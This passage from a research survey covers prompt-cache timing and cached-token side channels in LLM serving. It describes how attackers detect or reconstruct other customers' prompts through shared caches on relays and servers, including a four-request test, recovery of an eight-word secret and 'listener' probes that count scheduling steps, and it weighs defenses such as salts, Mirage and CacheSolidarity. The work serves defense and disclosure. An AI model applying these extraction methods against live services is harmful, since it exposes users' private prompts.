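CacheProbe shows only that one customer could detect a known text sent by another. Fahey warns that attackers might also reconstruct OpenRouter users' prompts. Gu and colleagues had tried to reconstruct prompts at major providers and failed, although Fahey writes that they had succeeded.

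Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but did not reply after Fahey sent an invitation. It does not appear to have responded publicly since. The June 2026 version of OpenRouter's guide to prompt caching explains how to get more cache hits but does not mention sharing between accounts. Its guide to *response caching*, a separate feature that stores finished answers, does state that each cache is limited to a single API key, the credential a customer sends with each request.

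### A broader test of relays

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined relays more widely in *KeyPooling*, relying on cached-token counts rather than timing. In a set of 380 responses, timing separated cache hits from misses barely better than chance, although the researchers had not designed that data set to measure time to first token.

The basic test takes four requests. One customer sends a new random prompt, a second customer sends the same prompt, the first sends it again, and the second sends an unrelated prompt. If the cached-token counts are 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0, the second customer has read the first customer's entry. If they are 0, 0, 1,408 and 0, the cache works and keeps the customers' entries separate. Without the third request, a service that failed to cache the prompt would look safe.

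The researchers applied this test to OpenRouter, using the 28 proprietary chat models that met their criteria and appeared in its daily rankings between July 26 and August 1, 2026. They found cache reads between accounts for 12 models. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and they did not test the other four. The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the eligible models and 7.1% of OpenRouter's total. These percentages do not measure how much traffic was exposed, because the researchers used one pair of accounts and a model can have several routes.

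None of the five open-source relay programs examined gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When two customers used the same OpenAI or Anthropic account, all five programs let one customer read the other's cache entries.

A relay operator can't always solve this by opening more accounts. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organization, and OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request. A relay with thousands of customers would have to put some of them in the same workspace or organization.

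### Recovering eight words through a relay

Sun and colleagues went beyond membership inference on one unnamed commercial relay. An account they controlled sent about 960 words known to the attacker, followed by a secret sequence of eight words, each drawn from the same four single-token words.

The attacker added each of the four words in turn to the known text and read the cached-token count. At the first position, the three wrong words each gave 1,126 cached tokens, while the correct word, "bone", gave 1,127. The attacker then added "bone" to the known text and moved to the next position.

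Because the attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, the researchers tested each candidate only once against the victim's text. They compared the result with that of a reference prompt of the same length that the victim had not sent. When they repeated the procedure without a victim, the difference between the words disappeared.

The attack recovered all eight words using 128 requests, or 258 including the victim's requests and the control run. There were 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536, possible sequences, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

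This is reconstruction on a live service, but under favorable conditions. The attacker knew the four possible words, and the counts changed by a single token. Two other runs, with eight candidate words, stopped because one response in each missed the cached beginning. Testing eight positions with a list of 2,048 words would take 98,370 requests, including the control run. Sun and colleagues found no stable way to extract arbitrary text from a commercial service.

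The attack also depends on how precisely a service reports its cache use. On models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI rounds the reported number of cached tokens down to a multiple of 128. On newer models, it counts only up to a saved breakpoint, such as the end of a message. Neither method would normally reveal a match one token at a time.

### Sharing only the public part

Relays have a reason to keep sharing some cached text between users. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor send thousands of tokens of publicly known instructions before a user's request, and reusing this text saves money without revealing anything private. However, an attacker can reproduce the same instructions to reach the minimum length for caching.

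Sun and colleagues propose that relays share the public instructions and separate customers just before the first private token. The relay would derive a secret value from each customer's identity and use it to keep later cache entries apart. They simulated this with 5,713 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, placed after five sets of public instructions. The estimated cost was 1.7 to 2.5% higher than with unrestricted sharing, whereas separating customers starting at the first token multiplied the cost by 2.29 to 3.14.

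The method works only if the relay correctly identifies what is public and the provider enforces the separation. Sun and colleagues found no provider that guaranteed API customers this enforcement. When they gave each relay customer a different OpenAI cache key, reads between customers fell from three out of three to none. OpenAI now recommends separate keys for this purpose, but a key applies to the whole request, so customers with different keys also lose the savings from shared public instructions.

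## Defenses and their limits, 2024 to 2026

Giving every customer a separate cache stops one customer from detecting another's prompts, but it loses the savings on text that many customers send. Most defenses proposed since 2024 try to keep some of those savings. Some share only text that seems harmless, while others share everything and disguise the cache hits.

### Separating the caches

Gu and colleagues recommend per-user caching and expect it to keep many of the benefits of a shared cache, since different users' prompts rarely begin with the same long stretch of text. They also want providers to disclose who shares a cache, so that a company can set up separate organizations for employees with different access. For leaks about a model's design, like the one at OpenAI, the strongest remedy is to turn caching off.

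The vLLM project acknowledged the leak in a security advisory of May 2025, CVE-2025-46570, and rated its severity low. Version 0.9.0 added cache salts as an optional remedy. The operator attaches a salt to each request, and vLLM mixes it into the label of the prompt's first block:

label 1 = hash(salt, tokens 1 to 16)

label 2 = hash(label 1, tokens 17 to 32)

A different salt therefore changes every label, so customers with different salts can't hit each other's cache entries even if they send identical prompts. Customers who trust each other can use the same salt to share entries.

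The salt protects a customer only if attackers can't supply it. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) proposes computing the salt from the customer's identity and a secret key on the server, which adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. Recomputing shared text takes far longer. On an A100 running a 7-billion-parameter model, Addagada measured a time to first token of 150 milliseconds for a prompt with an uncached 2,119-token prefix and 33 milliseconds once the prefix was cached.

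When a service gives users separate caches, the amount of reuse it loses depends on how much their prompts overlap. Pennas and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of public prompt collections that found up to 30% prefix reuse across users. In their own tests, separate caches lost almost no reuse when users repeated only their own prompts, but the hit rate fell to zero when prompts overlapped only between different users.

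Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that separate caches raised the median time to first token by 44 to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model answering public prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, while one with a shared cache sustained about 1.6 times that throughput. Both groups built alternatives to separate caches and chose their own workloads. A service whose prompts overlap less would lose less performance by separating its caches.

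Addagada suggests adding the salt only where the shared part of a prompt ends, much as *KeyPooling* proposes for relays. A prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones would then take about 41 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the time saved by full sharing. Addagada calculated this figure rather than measuring it. vLLM would need a new setting to support the method, and an attacker could still find out whether someone had recently used the shared template.

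Salts don't work for semantic caches, which match questions by similarity rather than by label. Operators of these caches have to give each customer a separate store of answers. Salts also can't separate people whom the operator can't tell apart, such as the customers of a relay that uses one account. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that providers accept a salt from whichever company knows who the users are.

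### Sharing only some text

Song and colleagues proposed that servers reuse cached text only in groups of at least two, three or four tokens. An attacker then needs more guesses, but each correct one is easier to recognize because it saves more time. The researchers therefore expect attacks to take more effort but remain accurate.

A minimum length gives little protection to text that is mostly predictable. Addagada gives the example of a banking prompt in which only an eight-digit account number varies. Even with 16-token blocks, an attacker has at most 100 million numbers to try, and perhaps 10,000 to a million if the first digits identify the branch. The attacker needs only one request to check whether someone has asked about a particular account.

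For semantic caches, Song and colleagues suggest removing private details from a question before searching for similar questions. This added about 4% overhead in preliminary experiments. The defense depends on software recognizing which details are private.

SafeKV, which Chu, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, also depends on such judgments. It keeps new blocks private until a detector, which combines fixed rules with a language model, clears them for sharing. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) cites the developers' findings that SafeKV stopped more than 94% of attacks on average and, on a 235-billion-parameter model, reduced the added time to first token from 50% to 12%. But if the detector mistakes a private prompt for a public one, that prompt has no protection. In Yan and Zhang's tests on a small model, an attack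 that recovers one hidden token succeeded against SafeKV in up to 2% of cases. Without a defense, it succeeded in 6% of cases on the same model and 92% on the largest.

CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues built on vLLM, tracks which users reuse which cached blocks, regardless of the blocks' content. It records the user who first sent each block as its owner. When another user's prompt hits some of the owner's blocks and then diverges, CacheSolidarity flags the last block the two prompts share. From then on, other users can reuse blocks up to that block but not the owner's blocks after it.

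Suppose an attacker tries one name after another to find the patient's name that follows a standard medical template. With CacheSolidarity, the first wrong guess puts a flag at the end of the template, so the response to the right name is as slow as the responses to the wrong ones. Pennas and colleagues tested this with 20 guesses. The ninth guess, which was correct, stood out clearly on ordinary vLLM but not with CacheSolidarity.

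Across five workloads, the method kept performance within roughly 5 to 10% of that of unrestricted sharing. Compared with separate caches, it increased reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30%.

Pennas and colleagues state two exceptions to their security guarantee. CacheSolidarity doesn't protect the first block of a prompt, and it doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is correct unless the flag is already set. The second exception matters most for membership inference, because an attacker who already has the whole text needs only one guess.

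Sun and Xiao tested this case. They measured an attack by its advantage, the probability that it answers "cached" when a text is in the cache minus the probability that it gives the same answer when the text is not. Random guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. Against CacheSolidarity, a first guess had an advantage of 0.98. The flags also leaked information, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, because a flag left by the victim's request changes how much of a later probe can hit the cache.

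### Disguising hits

A provider could instead share the whole cache and delay hits so that they take as long as misses. Gu and colleagues point out that customers would lose the faster responses, but the provider would still save GPU time.

Adding random delays is simpler. Addagada, whose main proposal is the salt, also simulated this defense. With cache hits taking 5 milliseconds and misses 50, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds cut the success of a simulated PromptPeek attack from 100% to below 1%. This is weak evidence about the original PromptPeek, which uses the order of answers, because Addagada modeled it as an attack on response times. The noise had no effect on the simulated InputSnatch attack, which could check directly whether a text was in the cache.

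Mirage delays responses only when someone appears to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix. The operator decides which prefixes are sensitive and can mark all of them. By default, the first continuation runs at full speed, and a second one soon afterward triggers a lockdown.

During a lockdown, Mirage holds each response until about 97% of recent cache misses would have responded, plus a margin. It delays all later tokens by the same amount, since otherwise they would pile up and arrive in a burst. It also shuffles the answers to simultaneous guesses, which counters attacks that rely on their order. If the guessing stops right after the second attempt, the lockdown ends after about 138 seconds.

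On the 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage reduced the success rates of three published attacks from 59–92% to at most 0.4%. Public prompts took at most 1.5% longer than without a defense. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds normally and 418 milliseconds during a lockdown.

Yan and Zhang prove a limit on what an attacker can learn from a response that Mirage has delayed. The proof makes three assumptions:

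- Mirage counts all the guesses under the same prefix and has started the lockdown.
- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the timing of later tokens reveals nothing more about whether the prompt hit the cache.
- The distributions of first-token times for hits and misses differ by at most a small amount, δ.

Under these assumptions, no analysis of one delayed response can give an attacker an advantage greater than δ. Yan and Zhang estimate from experiments that δ is about 0.06, so an attacker would need about 17 delayed probes to learn one bit. A better method of telling cache hits from misses could show that δ is larger. Their own classifiers scored between 0.53 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did best on the largest model.

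The proof concerns prompt reconstruction, which takes many guesses. Someone checking for a known document needs only one guess, and by default Mirage doesn't delay the first. An operator can change that default, but then every sensitive request takes about 417 milliseconds, even when nobody is attacking. Mirage also keeps a separate count for each logged-in user, so an attacker with ten accounts could apparently make ten undelayed guesses.

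### The saved time reaches other requests

Sun and Xiao identified a more general problem in November 2026. When a request hits the cache, the server skips some work and reaches the next requests in the queue sooner, even if the hit's own response time is hidden.

Serving programs process requests in steps, each with a token limit, and start the next step as soon as one ends. A cache hit therefore moves every request queued behind it forward by the full time it saves. With a 1,024-token hit on an idle server, all 16 requests behind it gained the full 68 to 69 milliseconds.

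An attacker can use this by sending a probe followed by "listeners", requests with unrelated text that ask for one token each. Suppose a step holds 2,048 tokens. The probe consists of the suspected text plus 48 new tokens, and the first listener has 2,000 tokens. If the suspected text is in the cache, the 48 new tokens and the listener exactly fill one step. If it isn't, the listener doesn't fit and finishes one step later.

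In Sun and Xiao's test, the listener's answer arrived about 153 milliseconds after an earlier reference answer on a cache hit and 304 to 309 milliseconds after it on a miss. Aligning requests with the step limit in this way made even a 16-token hit easy to detect, with an advantage of 0.987. Using the probe's own response time gave an advantage of only 0.07.

On a busy server, the attacker sends listeners before and after the probe in one short burst. Answers from the same step arrive together, so the attacker can tell where steps begin and end without measuring exact delays. Checking one text takes 20 to 176 requests. The attack works best when no other customer's request arrives during the burst, which can last about 76 milliseconds for a 1,024-token text.

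Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic from a commercial service on a single vLLM server. When the load was at most half the server's capacity, a single probe had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. One of 782 misses looked like a hit. Allowing for sampling error, they calculated that a positive result would be right at least 62% of the time if one in 100 candidate texts were in the cache.

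They then simulated a perfect disguise, in which the probe's response looked exactly like a miss. The listeners still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. Adding random delays to every response reduced the advantage to 0.1 only when the delays averaged 9 to 16 times the time shift caused by the hit, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. Addagada's 20-millisecond noise left the advantage above 0.98 for most of the hits they tested on an idle server.

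Sharing only public text did not protect private questions either, because the choice of text can reveal what the user wanted to know. In another test, an application looked up Wikipedia passages to answer a user's question. In 85 to 97% of trials, an attacker who knew when the user asked could tell which of four passages the application had retrieved first.

Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but judging from the two designs, their argument seems to apply to it. Mirage delays answers after the GPU has produced them, and the GPU moves on to other requests at full speed. Requests behind a disguised hit should therefore still finish early. Mirage would probably not delay the listeners, as long as they don't fall under a prefix that it has locked down. Yan and Zhang's proof covers only the probe's own response, so this attack could succeed even if the proof is correct.

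The attack only checks for known texts. Sun and Xiao also did not test any commercial services, whose details could make the attack harder. On a GPU where each step held 8,192 tokens, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45. When four servers took requests in turn, regardless of what they had cached, a single probe had an advantage of 0.02 to 0.11. This routing also reduces cache hits for honest customers.

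### Heavy traffic as protection

Abu Bakar's September 2026 study seems to support the opposite conclusion. It measured ordinary timing probes on a vLLM server while real users were using it. With only the users' normal traffic, the gap between average cache hit and miss times was 0.78 standard deviations. Adding two clients that sent continuous requests reduced the gap to 0.21, and adding more made no clear further difference.

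In a later experiment, a randomly chosen cache hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss in 65% of comparisons under normal traffic. This fell to 53%, close to chance, when extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the probing time, but rose to 57% when the overlap was nearly complete. Abu Bakar suggests that steady traffic disturbs the comparison less than intermittent traffic, but does not establish the cause. The drop also appeared on a two-GPU vLLM system, while tests on SGLang were inconclusive.

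Abu Bakar warns against relying on traffic as a defense, because an attacker can wait for a quiet period or repeat the measurement. Nine repetitions would raise the success rate to about 90% under normal traffic but only to 56% in the worst case. Repetition helps only if the attacker's probes don't spoil later measurements.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different signals. Traffic hides small delays, but it has less effect on an attacker who counts steps. Sun and Xiao also found that the probe's own response time became nearly useless under load. At a quarter and half of capacity, its advantage for a 1,024-token text was between −0.03 and 0.19, while the listeners' advantage stayed at 0.98 or above. At three quarters of capacity, the listeners' advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, partly because the server had already deleted some of the victim's blocks.

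### Why a noticeable benefit is also a leak

Sun and Xiao prove that no disguise can let customers benefit from each other's cached text while completely hiding its presence. If a customer can't tell whether someone else's text is in the cache, everything that customer sees, including response times, must follow the same pattern as if the text weren't there, so the customer gains nothing from it. If the cached text makes responses noticeably faster, the customer can tell that someone else has sent it.

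The proof also covers defenses that allow a little leakage. If the advantage for any one text is at most ε, a customer's gain from a text that *k* other accounts have sent is at most proportional to *k* × ε. For example, if response times are capped at one second, ε is 0.01 and five other accounts have sent the text, sharing can reduce the average response time by at most 50 milliseconds. For text that thousands of accounts send, the bound is too loose to rule out large savings. The result applies to customers who stay within ordinary rate limits.

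A shared cache can have zero leakage if only the provider benefits from the sharing. In Sun and Xiao's design, the server runs a simulated schedule in which customers never hit each other's cache entries. The real server skips work that is already cached but holds each answer until its time in the simulated schedule. Customers get the same service as they would with separate caches, and the provider gets idle GPU time, which may save electricity.

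The proof covers a single server and assumes that the server can release answers at exact times and that other requests in the same step don't affect a model's output. The provider also has to know how long the skipped work would have taken. It can only estimate this, so it must add a short wait to every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. In Sun and Xiao's example of a server constantly busy with new prompts, these waits would take 0.4 to 50 seconds to add up to the 68 milliseconds saved by one 1,024-token hit, depending on how accurate the estimates are.
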